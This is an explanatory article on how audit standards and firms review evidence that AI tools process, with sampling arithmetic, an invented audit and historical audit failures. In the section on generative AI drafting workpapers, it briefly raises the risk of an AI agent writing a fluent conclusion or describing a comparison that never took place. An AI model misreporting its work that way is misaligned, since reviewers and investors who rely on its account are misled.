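# How audit standard-setters and large audit firms handle human review of AI-processed evidence

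## Who reviews the evidence in an audit, and which parts does AI now process?

In a financial audit, an independent accounting firm examines the financial statements prepared by a company's management, including the balance sheet, income statement and explanatory notes. The firm gathers evidence about the statements and publishes an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly under the applicable accounting rules. Shareholders and lenders rely on that opinion because they have no access to the company's books.

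In an audit, junior staff at the accounting firm check the company's records, and more senior staff review their work. AI tools are used mainly in the junior staff's work, where they match invoices, read contracts and write up results. A reviewer may therefore now read an account of the evidence written by AI rather than by a colleague.

### Who makes the rules

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of US public companies and inspects the firms that must follow them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, oversees the PCAOB and must approve its standards. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024) approved the PCAOB's changes on "technology-assisted analysis" two months after the PCAOB filed them. The PCAOB uses this term for analysing electronic information with software as part of an audit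 procedure. The changes deal with technology-based tools in general, as the PCAOB explained in the Federal Register (2024), and are not specific to AI.

Most other countries start from the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB has no power over audit firms, so its standards bind auditors only where a country adopts them, often with local additions. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issues the national version and inspects the larger audits. Australia has its own Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB).

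The IAASB uses a wider term than the PCAOB does, "automated tools and techniques", which is deliberately broad enough to cover AI applications as well as older kinds of automation. According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), the IAASB proposed revisions to three standards in August 2026, including the one on audit evidence, and in November published the first of four guides on AI-enabled tools. The revisions are still proposals, and the guide creates no new requirements.

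### What the opinion promises

An audit opinion offers "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference, caused by error or fraud, between what the statements say and what the accounting rules require. The PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the standard on an auditor's general responsibilities, describes reasonable assurance as "a high level of assurance" that is not absolute, and it gives no percentage. An audit can therefore meet every requirement and still miss a misstatement. The auditor must reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an appropriately low level, and an auditor who cannot get enough evidence for that must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the audit.

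A missed misstatement matters if it is material, meaning that its size or nature could change the decisions of people who use the financial statements. US auditors take this test from the Supreme Court, which asked whether a reasonable investor would have viewed a fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2105*, the auditor sets one materiality amount for the statements as a whole and a lower amount, called tolerable misstatement, for each account. The account amounts are lower because errors in several accounts, each too small to matter alone, could together mislead an investor. Small misstatements can also be material because of their nature, such as those involving a deal between the company and one of its directors, but the PCAOB concedes that auditors ordinarily cannot design procedures to find misstatements that are material for that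 reason alone.

An auditor needs "sufficient appropriate evidence" to support the opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Higher risk calls for more evidence, but more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. This rule becomes important once software can test everything, because a tool that reads every invoice in a company's system collects a great deal of evidence, all of it from the company.

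Evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is generally considered more reliable than the company's own records. Evidence the auditor obtains directly ranks above second-hand evidence, and originals rank above copies. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must respond to signs that a document may be false. Not requiring that expertise seems riskier now that anyone can generate a convincing invoice. *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025), from Australia's AUASB, warns of AI-fabricated documents that appear to come from third parties, and suggests that auditors may have to rely more on confirmations obtained directly from those parties.

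Much of the evidence comes from tests of details, which are checks of individual items in an account. An auditor might check that a recorded sale happened by looking for the shipping record and the customer's payment. This does little to find sales that the company left out, so for those the auditor would start from the shipping records and look for the invoices. The auditor can test all the items in an account, specific items or a sample.

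The main alternative is an analytical procedure, which compares a recorded figure with an estimate based on other data, such as revenue with units shipped times average price. Software that scores every invoice by how unusual it is has features of both. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US public company audit firms, had already asked the PCAOB to reconsider its two-way classification and base the rules only on whether the evidence is sufficient and appropriate (CAQ, 2023).

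### An invented company

Suppose a company issued 400,000 sales invoices in a year, averaging $500 each and totaling $200 million. Its auditor has set tolerable misstatement for revenue at $4 million, or 2% of the total. The auditor uses an AI tool to read the 4,000 customer contracts behind those sales.

One false invoice of average size does not matter to this audit. It would take 8,000 of them, or 80,000 invoices each overstated by a tenth, to reach $4 million. But errors in accounting systems rarely occur one at a time. A wrong price file or cut-off date can affect thousands of invoices in a night.

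An error on a contract can matter much more than an error on an invoice. If sales are spread evenly, each contract governs $50,000 of revenue, a hundred times the average invoice. If the company should not have recorded any of the revenue from 80 contracts, those contracts alone would use up the whole $4 million. An AI tool could make that many errors by misreading one unusual clause the same way each time, even if it were right about 98% of the contracts.

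### The path of one workpaper

Suppose a junior auditor tests some of these invoices by hand. She compares each one with the shipping record and the payment, notes any differences and writes a conclusion. She records all of this in a workpaper, then signs off on it to show who prepared it and when.

A senior reads the workpaper next, usually followed by a manager. These ranks are the firms' custom. *AS 1201*, the PCAOB's standard on supervision, distinguishes only the engagement partner, who has primary responsibility for the audit, from other team members who help to supervise. The reviewer must evaluate whether the junior did and documented the work, whether the procedure achieved its objective, and whether the results support the conclusion. How closely the reviewer must look depends on factors including the risk of material misstatement and the skill of the person who did the work. The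 standard does not set a number of invoices that a reviewer must reopen, so a senior who sees a column of ticks may or may not check a few against the documents.

The partner must review enough of the file to determine that the team made its significant judgments properly and that the evidence supports the opinion, but she may never see a routine workpaper with no exceptions. She is still responsible for it, because under AS 1201, help from other reviewers does not "replace or reduce" her responsibility.

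This arrangement works if each reviewer knows how much the previous one did. In an illustrative case from a PCAOB staff paper on root causes, a firm traces a deficiency in the audit of an acquisition partly to the audit partner, who appeared to rely heavily on a senior manager new to the team. Two people were responsible for reviewing the work, but this may have given less protection than it appeared to.

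Before the firm can release its opinion, an engagement quality reviewer from outside the audit team must approve the release. The reviewer is normally another partner in the firm, must be competent to lead the audit and, with an exemption for some firms, cannot have led either of the two previous audits. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, the reviewer talks to the team, reads documentation and evaluates the significant judgments, including the choice of materiality and the response to significant risks. The reviewer cannot approve the release if they know of a significant deficiency, such as a lack of sufficient appropriate evidence.

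The quality reviewer does not go back through the invoices. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets standards for audits of private companies in the US, says in its version of the rule that a quality review is not an evaluation of whether the entire engagement complies with professional standards. In the invented audit, the quality reviewer would ask why the team considered $4 million tolerable and how it dealt with the risk of false revenue. If the junior had ticked an invoice that did not match, her senior would be most likely to notice.

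The last person who might review the evidence is a regulator's inspector, after the audit opinion has been issued. National Law Review's *Notes from an evening with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, written by two lawyers who hosted a PCAOB board member in 2026, puts the number of audits inspected at 50 to 60 a year for each of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Inspectors choose audits by risk, so a low-risk company's audit has a good chance of never being inspected.

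The PCAOB also plans to review fewer audit files. Its chair, Jim Logothetis, wants inspections to focus less on individual audits and more on firms' systems of quality control, according to Vien in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. The plan rests on QC 1000, a standard that requires firms to design such systems and report on them annually. The SEC gave it final clearance on 2 November 2026, and it takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). There is a decent case for the shift, since a bad review process can damage every audit a firm does. But any particular workpaper will probably get less outside review, just as firms are changing how they produce workpapers. According to the National Law Review, the PCAOB does not yet know what it means to inspect an audit that relied on AI.

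### What AI puts in front of the reviewer

Logothetis thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). Which part it does matters a lot to the people who review its work, because it changes the errors they have to catch.

The oldest and simplest use is to test every transaction. In the invented audit, software compares all 400,000 invoices with shipping and payment records, or scores each for how unusual it looks, and flags items for a person to investigate. One error to catch is dismissing a flagged invoice too easily, for example by assuming that the customer paid late or that the shipping date is a typo. The PCAOB requires auditors to determine whether flagged items indicate misstatements, and it adopted its 2024 amendments to reduce the risk that auditors issue opinions without relevant and reliable evidence.

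A false invoice that the software passed is much harder to catch, because the software never lists it for review. A made-up sale with a made-up shipping record and a circular payment could match perfectly. To find it, a person has to ask what the software compared, whether the data were complete and what kind of fraud would get through. This may be difficult with machine-learning tools. The AUASB points out that the logic of such a tool can change as it processes information, and that a reviewer may be unable to inspect the code or repeat the procedure.

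AI tools also pull facts out of documents. The tool reads the 4,000 contracts and fills in a table with a row for each contract and columns for price, delivery terms, renewal date and any right to return the goods. The reviewer sees the table and can spot some errors there, such as a renewal date earlier than the start date. But if the tool misses a clause that lets the customer return everything within a year, the table won't reveal the error, because the cell will read "none", exactly as it does for contracts with no such clause.

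The AUASB warns that AI summaries can be inaccurate, leave out important points or nuances, and take information out of context. For example, a tool may correctly report a contract's original delivery terms but not the later amendment that changed them. A person has to know that the amendment exists and open both documents, because the tool's table doesn't show the change.

In the third use, generative AI drafts the workpaper, including its conclusion. Firms have also begun to use agents, which are programs that carry out several steps in a row without a person directing each one. An agent might select invoices, fetch the supporting documents, compare them, decide which differences matter and write up the result. The senior then receives a workpaper that looks like the one the junior wrote after testing by hand, though perhaps no person has looked at an invoice yet.

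The reviewer then has to catch a conclusion that the evidence does not support, or a description of work that never took place. Language models can hallucinate, which means they state false things fluently, so a well-written explanation does not show that the agent did the comparison. An early mistake, such as fetching the wrong shipping file, can also make the conclusion worthless even if every later step is correct. The reviewer can find that mistake only by checking a record of the intermediate steps or going back to the documents.

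Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, is now chief assurance officer at Oath CPAs, an AI-focused firm that tests whole transaction populations and charges 25% less than traditional firms. In The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*, she describes the aim as "machine checking machine", with a human still accountable. Her main worries are hallucination and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Because she has a business interest in this kind of audit, her admission of these risks is more telling than her promotion of it. At Oath, a partner who is a certified public accountant still signs the opinion, and is therefore responsible for the invoices even if no one has opened them.

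## What does checking a sample prove, and what does it leave unproved?

Auditors stopped checking every invoice long before they had AI. Many early audits covered every transaction in the year, according to the AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide for practitioners. American companies then grew so fast at the start of the twentieth century that auditors began to test selected items instead.

Auditors had little theory to guide their testing. An audit program printed in the Federal Reserve Bulletin in 1917 called for auditors to select "a few book items" of inventory. In 1955 the AICPA's predecessor compared how much testing several accountants thought necessary for the same case-study audit and found no clear pattern.

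According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey of the statistical research, accountants knew by 1933 that random samples could give reliable estimates cheaply. But the usual formulas work badly on company accounts, because most items in an account are correct. If a sample contains no errors, the usual formula estimates the total error at zero, with a margin of error of zero. The formula isn't much better when a sample contains a few errors. In one simulation by Frost and Tamura, with 100 items sampled and 1% of all items overstated, the true error was above the top of a supposed 95% confidence interval nearly half the time, instead of the expected 2.5%.

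Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells worked on this problem with Frederick Stephan of Princeton, and in 1963 he presented a method that gives a sensible answer even when the sample contains no errors. The method, now called monetary unit sampling, samples dollars instead of invoices. The AICPA had accepted statistical sampling in 1962, but neither the AICPA nor the PCAOB has required auditors to use it. Auditors may instead use their judgment to choose the sample and weigh the results.

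### Two ways to be wrong

The international standard on sampling is ISA 530. Countries issue their own editions, such as the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025) and IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). The US equivalent is the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, which dates from the early 1980s. In both standards, audit sampling means applying a procedure to less than 100% of the items to reach a conclusion about all of them.

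Sampling risk is the risk that an auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one the auditor would have reached by applying the same procedure to every item. A full check by the same people using the same method could itself be wrong. For example, a junior auditor who cannot recognize a forged shipping record would miss it whether she checked a sample or every item, so her mistake is not due to sampling risk.

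A sample that is unrepresentative by chance can lead an auditor to accept a materially misstated account or to reject one that isn't. Auditors worry mainly about the first error because it can lead to a wrong audit opinion, while the second usually just creates extra work.

Non-sampling risk covers every reason for a wrong conclusion that is unrelated to sampling. The examples in the IAASA edition are an unsuitable procedure, misread evidence and a failure to recognize a misstatement. The PCAOB adds that asking customers to confirm what a company's books say they owe will not reveal debts the company never recorded. It also says that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. This guidance was written for people with paper files, but it also applies to software that tests whole populations, because testing everything removes only the sampling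 risk.

Auditors can calculate sampling risk and reduce it by testing more items. They can't do either with non-sampling risk, which no sampling method measures, according to the AICPA guide. The PCAOB holds that good planning, supervision and firm practice can reduce non-sampling risk to "a negligible level". That wording applies until an amended paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026. An appendix on sample sizes then assumes that the risk is negligible. This is a large assumption to make without evidence, and it depends on human review, including the senior's review of the junior's workpaper.

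Auditors can easily forget that a confidence interval doesn't measure how well the checks were done or whether the procedure suited its purpose. Felix (1978), in *Sampling Risk vs. Nonsampling Risk in the Auditor's Logic Process*, described a "number fixation" among the audit staff he talked to. When asked about evidence in general, they could discuss the quality of their assistants' work and the suitability of the procedure. Once they had a confidence interval, they talked as if it covered both.

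Felix gives the example of a utility company whose move to a new computer system had caused many errors in customer accounts. The auditors wrote to about 650 of some 240,000 residential customers, asking them to confirm what they owed. The company's figure of $6.96 million fell inside the resulting 95% interval of $6.81 million to $7.08 million, and the auditors wrote that they were 95% confident the balance was fairly stated.

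Felix estimated that the remaining sampling risk was tiny. But the team had planned the work believing that residential customers were not very good at understanding requests to confirm a balance. If a customer signs the form without checking the bill, a wrong balance appears correct. Writing to more customers like that would have narrowed the confidence interval without fixing this problem. Felix thought the auditors should ask whether they had found the errors they expected and, if not, whether their procedure could have found them.

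### Testing 150 invoices out of 400,000

In the invented audit, the company recorded $200 million of revenue on 400,000 invoices, and the auditor can tolerate a misstatement of $4 million. With monetary unit sampling, she treats the revenue as 200 million separate dollars, picks some at random and examines the invoice each belongs to. A $5,000 invoice is therefore ten times as likely to be selected as a $500 invoice. This suits a search for overstatements, because a larger invoice can contain a larger overstatement.

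She calculates the sample size by multiplying the book value by a confidence factor and dividing by tolerable misstatement. For 95% confidence with no errors expected, the factor is 3.0:

$200 million × 3.0 / $4 million = 150 items

The factor of 3.0 is a shortcut for a probability calculation. If revenue is overstated by $4 million, 2% of the recorded dollars are false, and a randomly chosen dollar has a 98% chance of being good. The chance that 150 of them are all good is 0.98^150, or about 4.8%. So if the misstatement were as large as the auditor can tolerate, she would see a clean sample less than one time in twenty. The 3.0 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

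This means that if revenue were overstated by $4 million or more, a sample like this would include at least one error at least 95% of the time, and a reviewer who recognized the error would know that something was wrong. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that revenue is right.

The formula for sample size doesn't include the number of invoices, so 150 can be enough for 400,000. If the company had issued 4 million invoices averaging $50, the auditor would still need 150. She would need more if revenue were higher and tolerable misstatement stayed the same.

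To select the items, she can divide $200 million by 150, which gives an interval of about $1.33 million. She picks a random starting dollar in the first interval and takes every 1.33-millionth dollar after it. An invoice larger than the interval is certain to be selected.

Now suppose that 149 invoices are correct and one is overstated by 20%: the company recorded $500 when it should have recorded $400. The auditor works out an upper limit for the total overstatement, using what statisticians call the Stringer bound. With no errors, the limit is 3.0 times the interval, or $4 million. One error raises the 95% factor from 3.0 to 4.75, and she counts the increase of 1.75 only to the extent that the invoice was wrong:

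1.75 × 20% × $1.33 million = about $0.47 million

With a $100 error on one invoice, the upper limit is now about $4.47 million, which is more than she can tolerate. She therefore can't accept the $200 million of revenue at the confidence she planned.

This result is somewhat harsh. Her best estimate of the total overstatement is only 20% of one interval, or about $267,000, but the limit is too high because she planned for a sample with no errors. If she had allowed for one small error from the start, she would have needed 168 invoices. The Stringer bound is also cautious. The simulations collected in *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* suggest that it provides at least the stated confidence level, but that it can greatly exaggerate the error in an account with few mistakes. According to the survey, nobody has satisfactorily explained why the formula has the form it does.

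An auditor who relies on judgment might accept the same account. In a PCAOB example, tolerable misstatement is $50,000 and the error projected from an appropriate sample is $10,000, a fifth of that, so the auditor may be reasonably assured that the true misstatement is tolerable. In the invented audit, the projected error is a fifteenth of the tolerable amount. Two competent auditors could therefore look at the same 150 invoices and disagree about whether they had done enough.

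Both of them depend on someone noticing the error. If the junior found that one of the sampled invoices was entirely fictitious, the upper limit would be about $6.33 million. But if she accepted the false shipping record behind it, she would record 150 correct invoices and a limit of $4 million, the same as for a sample with no errors.

### How firms set their sample sizes

A sample of 150 is large for audit practice. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts at the national offices of the Big Four and two other international firms. For tests of details, typical samples ran from 1 to 200 items, and most were between 10 and 100. Four of the six firms emphasized statistical methods for these tests, mainly monetary unit sampling. By contrast, auditors in *Sampling practices of auditors in public accounting, industry,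 and government* (Hall, 2002) reported using nonstatistical methods for most of their sampling.

Auditors often plan for less than 95% confidence, which allows smaller samples. The firms required confidence levels from 30% to 96% for tests of details. A low level can be reasonable because a sample is rarely the only evidence about an account. The expert at the firm with the 30% level considered it appropriate when the account was low-risk, the company's controls were good and analytical procedures were effective.

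The PCAOB illustrates this with a simple model. The auditor starts with the overall risk she will accept, say 5%, and divides it by her estimates of the other risks: that a material misstatement arises, that the company's controls miss it, and that her other procedures miss it. The result is the risk she can accept in the sample.

The model greatly changes the sample size in the invented audit. If the auditor assumes that a misstatement would arise and that neither the controls nor her other procedures would catch it, she needs the full 150 invoices. If she thinks the controls and her other procedures would each miss half of the misstatements that reach them, she can accept a 20% risk in the sample and needs 81 invoices. If she thinks each would miss only 30%, she can accept a risk of about 55% and needs 30 invoices. At 30% confidence, she would need 18.

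Calculating a sample size from an auditor's estimates is fine if the estimates are right, but they are opinions, and nobody measures them. An auditor who has time to test only 30 invoices could start from 30 and work backwards to the estimates that justify it. Her workpaper would look just like that of a colleague who made the estimates first, so the senior reviewing it would have to question the estimates themselves. The PCAOB sensibly does not intend the model as a complete formula, but that leaves auditors plenty of room to let the budget influence their judgment.

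The way auditors pick items can also weaken a sample. In haphazard selection, the auditor picks items without a structured method while trying to avoid bias. Christensen and colleagues point to evidence that auditors may struggle to pick unbiased samples by hand. Five of the six firms allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls, and only one of those five required a larger sample when auditors used it. Random selection takes a few seconds in a spreadsheet, so it's hard to see what the firms gain by allowing haphazard selection.

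When auditors find an error in a sample, ISA 530 requires them to project it to the whole population unless they can show with a high degree of certainty that it is an anomaly, meaning an error that does not represent the rest. The standard describes these as "extremely rare circumstances". One firm in the survey banned treating errors as anomalies. At another, the expert said that teams did so less than half of the time and didn't need to consult anyone outside the team. "Less than half" is imprecise, but it doesn't suggest that the practice is extremely rare. Another expert said that teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small, a mistake someone could also make with the $100 invoice.

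Durney, Elder and Glover (2014), in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, found that auditors followed the standards more closely than earlier research had reported. They also found low error rates, and concluded that the criticisms of audit sampling may not be a serious concern in most cases. This seems reasonable for simple accounts, since a poor projection does little harm when there are few errors to project. But field data presumably include only the errors that auditors noticed. Error rates also vary a lot between accounts. In audits that Johnson, Leitch and Neter studied in 1981, the median error rate was 2.4% for accounts receivable and 15.4% for inventory, though these data sets were chosen because they contained many errors.

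### Rereading 59 contracts

Suppose the senior in the invented audit wants to check the table that the AI tool made from 4,000 customer contracts. She picks 59 contracts at random, rereads them and compares each with its row in the table. She finds no mistakes.

The senior probably borrowed the number 59 from tests of controls, which check whether company staff followed a procedure, such as approving each payment. It is the top of the range that Christensen and colleagues calculated from the firms' answers, and the PCAOB uses a similar example with 60 items. If a share p of the contracts contain an error, the chance that 59 random contracts contain none is (1 − p)^59, which equals 5% when p is 4.95%. Finding none therefore lets her say, with 95% confidence, that the tool made errors in fewer than 5% of the contracts.

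But this assumes that she would have noticed every error in the contracts she reread. Let d be her detection probability, the chance that she notices an error when she examines a contract that contains one. For any contract she picks, the chance that it contains an error and she notices it is p × d. The chance that she gets through n contracts without noticing an error is therefore (1 − pd)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

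(1 − pd)^n = 0.05, so p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

For 59 contracts, the limit is roughly 5% divided by d. If she notices half of the errors, the limit is about 10%. The formula with d and the figures below are the author's own and do not come from an auditing standard. The last column shows how many contracts she would have to reread, without noticing an error, to lower the limit to 2%.

| Detection probability | Upper limit on error rate after 59 contracts | Contracts with errors, out of 4,000 | Contracts to reread for a 2% limit |
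|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 198 | 149 |
| 80% | 6.2% | 248 | 186 |
| 50% | 9.9% | 396 | 299 |
| 20% | 24.8% | 990 | 748 |

The 2% limit matches the 80 contracts that could use up the tolerable $4 million on their own, so a sample of 59 contracts is too small even if the reader makes no mistakes. A 5% limit can make sense in a test of controls because, as the PCAOB notes, a payment that lacks a required approval may still be proper and correctly recorded. Some of the tool's errors will also be harmless, such as a wrong renewal date that doesn't affect this year's revenue, but a missed right of return may not be.

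If the senior finds an error, the limits go up. One error in 59 contracts puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 8% if she notices every error and about 16% if she notices half. A careless reviewer is less likely to find that error, so she will tend to report a better result than a careful colleague who checked the same contracts.

The senior's workpaper will show that she reread 59 contracts, but not d, the share of errors she catches. Unless someone has estimated d, for example by planting known errors among the contracts, anyone who claims that the error rate is below 5% is assuming that d is 100%. This is another example of Felix's number fixation, with a language model in place of the utility's customers.

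The calculation also makes the generous assumption that d is the same for every error. A reviewer may notice nearly all wrong prices but almost no missing return clauses, because she can check a price against a figure on the page but has to read the whole contract to find a missing clause. If she doesn't understand how a certain clause affects revenue, d is zero for that type of error, and she wouldn't find it even if she reread all 4,000 contracts.

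### Errors concentrated in one type of contract

A random sample works best when errors are scattered, and the errors of a tool that keeps misreading one unusual clause are not.

Suppose 40 of the 4,000 contracts, or 1%, are with distributors who can return unsold goods, and the tool misses this right in all 40. A random sample of 59 contracts has about a 55% chance of including none of them, so even a reviewer who catches every error in the sample would more likely than not find none. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors, the chance of finding none rises to about 74%. Distributors may also buy more than other customers. If each of the 40 contracts covers $200,000 of revenue, together they cover $8 million, twice what the auditor can tolerate.

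Picking contracts by the dollars they govern, as in monetary unit sampling, would help. The 40 distributor contracts account for 4% of revenue, so 59 randomly chosen dollars would miss all of them only about 9% of the time. Treating the distributor contracts as a separate group would be better still. ISA 530 lets auditors divide a population into groups with similar characteristics (stratification), and auditors can apply the result from one group only to that group. Here the senior could read all 40, which is less work than the random sample.

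To do this, she has to know that the distributor contracts exist and be able to find them. She would do better to look for them using a source the tool did not produce, such as the sales department's customer list or the company's record of returned goods, than to sort the tool's own table. If the tool recorded "none" under rights of return for all 40, sorting by that column would put them among the ordinary contracts.

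If the senior finds one misread distributor contract, she should look for the same wording in the other contracts, even if the error was worth only a few dollars. The IAASA edition suggests that when errors share a feature, such as a product line or a location, the auditor may identify every item with that feature and test those items too. This advice suits software errors well.

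## How has human checking in audits failed before?

Rereading 59 contracts proves little if the reviewer doesn't notice errors. In several well-documented audit failures, auditors had contrary evidence in front of them and didn't question it. In others, they accepted records that only the client could vouch for, or signed off on reviews that never happened.

### Records that agreed with one another

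McKesson & Robbins, a large American drug company, reported $87 million of assets in its 1937 accounts. In 1938 about $19 million of that turned out not to exist, roughly half of it stock and half money owed by customers. The company's president, who called himself F. Donald Coster, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. He and his brothers had invented a trade in crude drugs, in which the company supposedly bought goods from Canadian suppliers, left them in the suppliers' warehouses and sold them abroad.

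The auditor, Price Waterhouse, had invoices, stock lists and signed statements from the suppliers that they were holding the goods. The documents matched because Musica's group had produced them all. Price Waterhouse's staff did not visit the warehouses or write to the customers, and the profession did not then require them to. The SEC's 1940 report accepted that the audit had broadly followed the usual procedures of its day but still blamed the auditors for a lack of vigilance and curiosity about the evidence.

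In 1939 the accountants' professional body made it normal procedure for auditors to attend the stock count and to ask customers directly what they owed. Both steps give the auditor evidence that the company's clerks did not produce. More matching paperwork would have been useless, since the brothers could have typed as much as the auditors asked for.

By 2020, auditors routinely asked outsiders to confirm balances, but they could still ask the wrong outsider. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash and half of its revenue did not exist. The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) reports that EY had given the company unqualified opinions for more than a decade. The cash was supposed to be in accounts that a trustee held for Wirecard in Asia. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that EY had for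 years relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard instead of getting the balances from the bank in Singapore. A reviewer at EY would have seen a third party's confirmation in the file, which looks like strong evidence if the reviewer doesn't check who chose the third party.

EY said in its defense that several parties had colluded in an elaborate fraud to deceive it. That is true, and no audit catches every such fraud. But this one was exposed quickly once someone asked the banks. In June 2020 the two Philippine banks that were by then supposed to hold the money said that Wirecard was not their client.

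Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in EY's audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It took action against the firm and five auditors, while seven others gave up their licenses, which ended their cases. Bloomberg Law's *EY Germany Handed Two-Year Ban After Wirecard Audit Failures* reports that EY was fined €500,000 and banned for two years from new audits of "public interest" companies, except contract renewals. The fine was tiny compared with the missing cash, and EY probably suffered more from losing audit clients such as Commerzbank. Germany also changed its law in 2021, shortening the time one firm may audit a listed company and raising auditors' liability.

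### Contradictions already in the file

Carillion, a British construction and services company audited by KPMG, went into liquidation in January 2018. KPMG could have found the trouble without outside confirmation, because much of the contrary evidence was in its own files.

KPMG signed its opinion on Carillion's 2016 accounts on 1 March 2017. By September, Carillion had announced £1.045 billion of expected provisions, mainly for losses on contracts, according to the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023). A company records profit on a long construction contract as the work proceeds, using forecasts of the contract's total revenue and cost, so an optimistic forecast raises the current year's profit. If the forecast shows an overall loss, the company has to recognize that loss immediately.

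According to the FRC's *Summary of Findings in Decision 1*, the auditors had identified a downside scenario on the "higher risk" contracts with a combined exposure of more than £250 million. Adding other contracts with similar risks brought the total above £600 million. They nevertheless concluded that a provision of £50.1 million was reasonable.

KPMG's actuaries told the Carillion audit team that the pension assumptions were likely to produce a liability "at the extreme weak limit". Moving some of the assumptions to the middle of KPMG's range would have added at least £200 million to the liability. The audit team also knew that a customer was accusing Carillion of falsifying records, and that work by a separate KPMG team supported the accusation. The audit team did not get enough evidence to judge whether the accounts properly reflected the claim.

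KPMG also tested only certain contracts in detail and did very little work on the rest, which accounted for £1.4 billion of revenue in 2016. This gap doesn't explain the main failure, because all eight of the big contracts in the FRC's findings were among Carillion's most significant, and KPMG had itself marked seven of them as needing the most judgment and challenge. Checking more contracts in the same way would not have fixed that failure, because KPMG would have accepted those forecasts too.

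According to the FRC, Carillion was a very important client for KPMG and for key members of the team, which put their objectivity at risk. In several instances the lead partner, Peter Meehan, and others accepted the presentation that suited Carillion's management. The FRC found no dishonesty in these audits and considered most of the breaches unintentional. An auditor can sincerely believe a client's explanation because rejecting it would be awkward and expensive.

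The FRC's second decision concerned the 2013 audit, under a different partner. Carillion had hired a new IT provider while receiving large sums from it for intellectual property and toward the cost of leaving the old provider. Carillion treated the deals as unrelated, which significantly increased its profit. A supplier that pays a new customer may recover the money through its fees, but KPMG did not obtain enough evidence to justify treating the deals separately.

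The FRC fined KPMG £30 million across the two decisions, reduced to £21 million for the firm's cooperation and admissions. It also ordered KPMG to report on whether its reforms since 2017 were enough to prevent a repeat. In February 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK markets, censured Carillion itself for market abuse and breaches of the listing rules (*Final Notice*, 2026).

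### Reviews that existed only on paper

KPMG's Carillion file also gave a misleading record of who had checked the work and when it was finished. On occasions Meehan told the team to record that he had reviewed workpapers without making sure that he had, which the FRC treated as a failure of integrity. The team finished some procedures more than six weeks after the date of the audit report, but the final file recorded them as done before it.

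BF Borgers, an American audit firm, did this on a much larger scale. The SEC (2024) found that the firm's staff copied workpapers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates and presented them as the current year's work. The workpapers described planning meetings that never took place. They also recorded reviews by the firm's owner, Benjamin Borgers, and by an engagement quality reviewer.

According to Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Permanently Bans BF Borgers and Its Owner Benjamin Borgers*, Borgers gave one staff member usernames for the staff auditor, the partner and the quality reviewer, and that person signed off as all three within seconds. BF Borgers had no quality reviewer for the audits and reviews behind at least 1,625 public filings and disclosures between January 2021 and June 2023.

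Every box had a name and date, but a reader who compared this year's file with last year's, or looked at the times of the sign-offs, would have had good reason to suspect that nobody had done the work.

The SEC found that at least 75% of the filings that used the firm's work in that period rested on audits or reviews that did not meet PCAOB standards. The firm and its owner settled without admitting or denying the findings, paying a combined $14 million and accepting permanent bans from practicing before the SEC. Quality review was already required, so the remedy was to remove a firm that ignored the rules.

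### Why people sign without looking

Borgers was running a sham, but ordinary auditors also have reasons to skip a check. These reasons are weaker but more widespread, and the most studied is time pressure. Firms budget hours for each part of an audit, and staff who go over budget have to explain why.

Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor Time Budget Pressure*, surveyed audit seniors at large firms in Ireland about shortcuts, including premature sign-off (signing for a procedure before completing it) and accepting weak explanations from clients. Seniors who found their time budgets harder to meet reported more of these shortcuts. Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2003) also found Australian auditors willing to admit to such behavior.

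Surveys like these can't show how many workpapers are affected. People may understate their own misconduct, and someone who cuts corners may find it convenient to blame the budget. Still, it is plausible that tight budgets lead people to cut corners, and the way staff respond can keep budgets tight. Otley and Pierce also asked about unrecorded working hours. If a team meets an unrealistic budget by not recording all its hours, the budget looks achievable and the next team gets the same one.

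In the invented audit, suppose the senior has four hours to reread 59 contracts, or about four minutes each. She reads 20 carefully, finds no errors and signs for all 59. The workpaper then appears to show that the AI tool made errors in fewer than 5% of the 4,000 contracts. Finding no errors in 20 contracts only supports a limit of about 14%, or 560 contracts. Her manager can't tell from the workpaper that she skipped 39, because it would say the same thing if she had read them all.

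Auditors can also learn that asking questions is bad for their careers. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and colleagues (2016) ran experiments in which auditors evaluated a subordinate who had followed up on an inconsistency. The evaluators gave lower ratings when the extra work found no misstatement than when it found one, even though the decision to investigate was equally appropriate.

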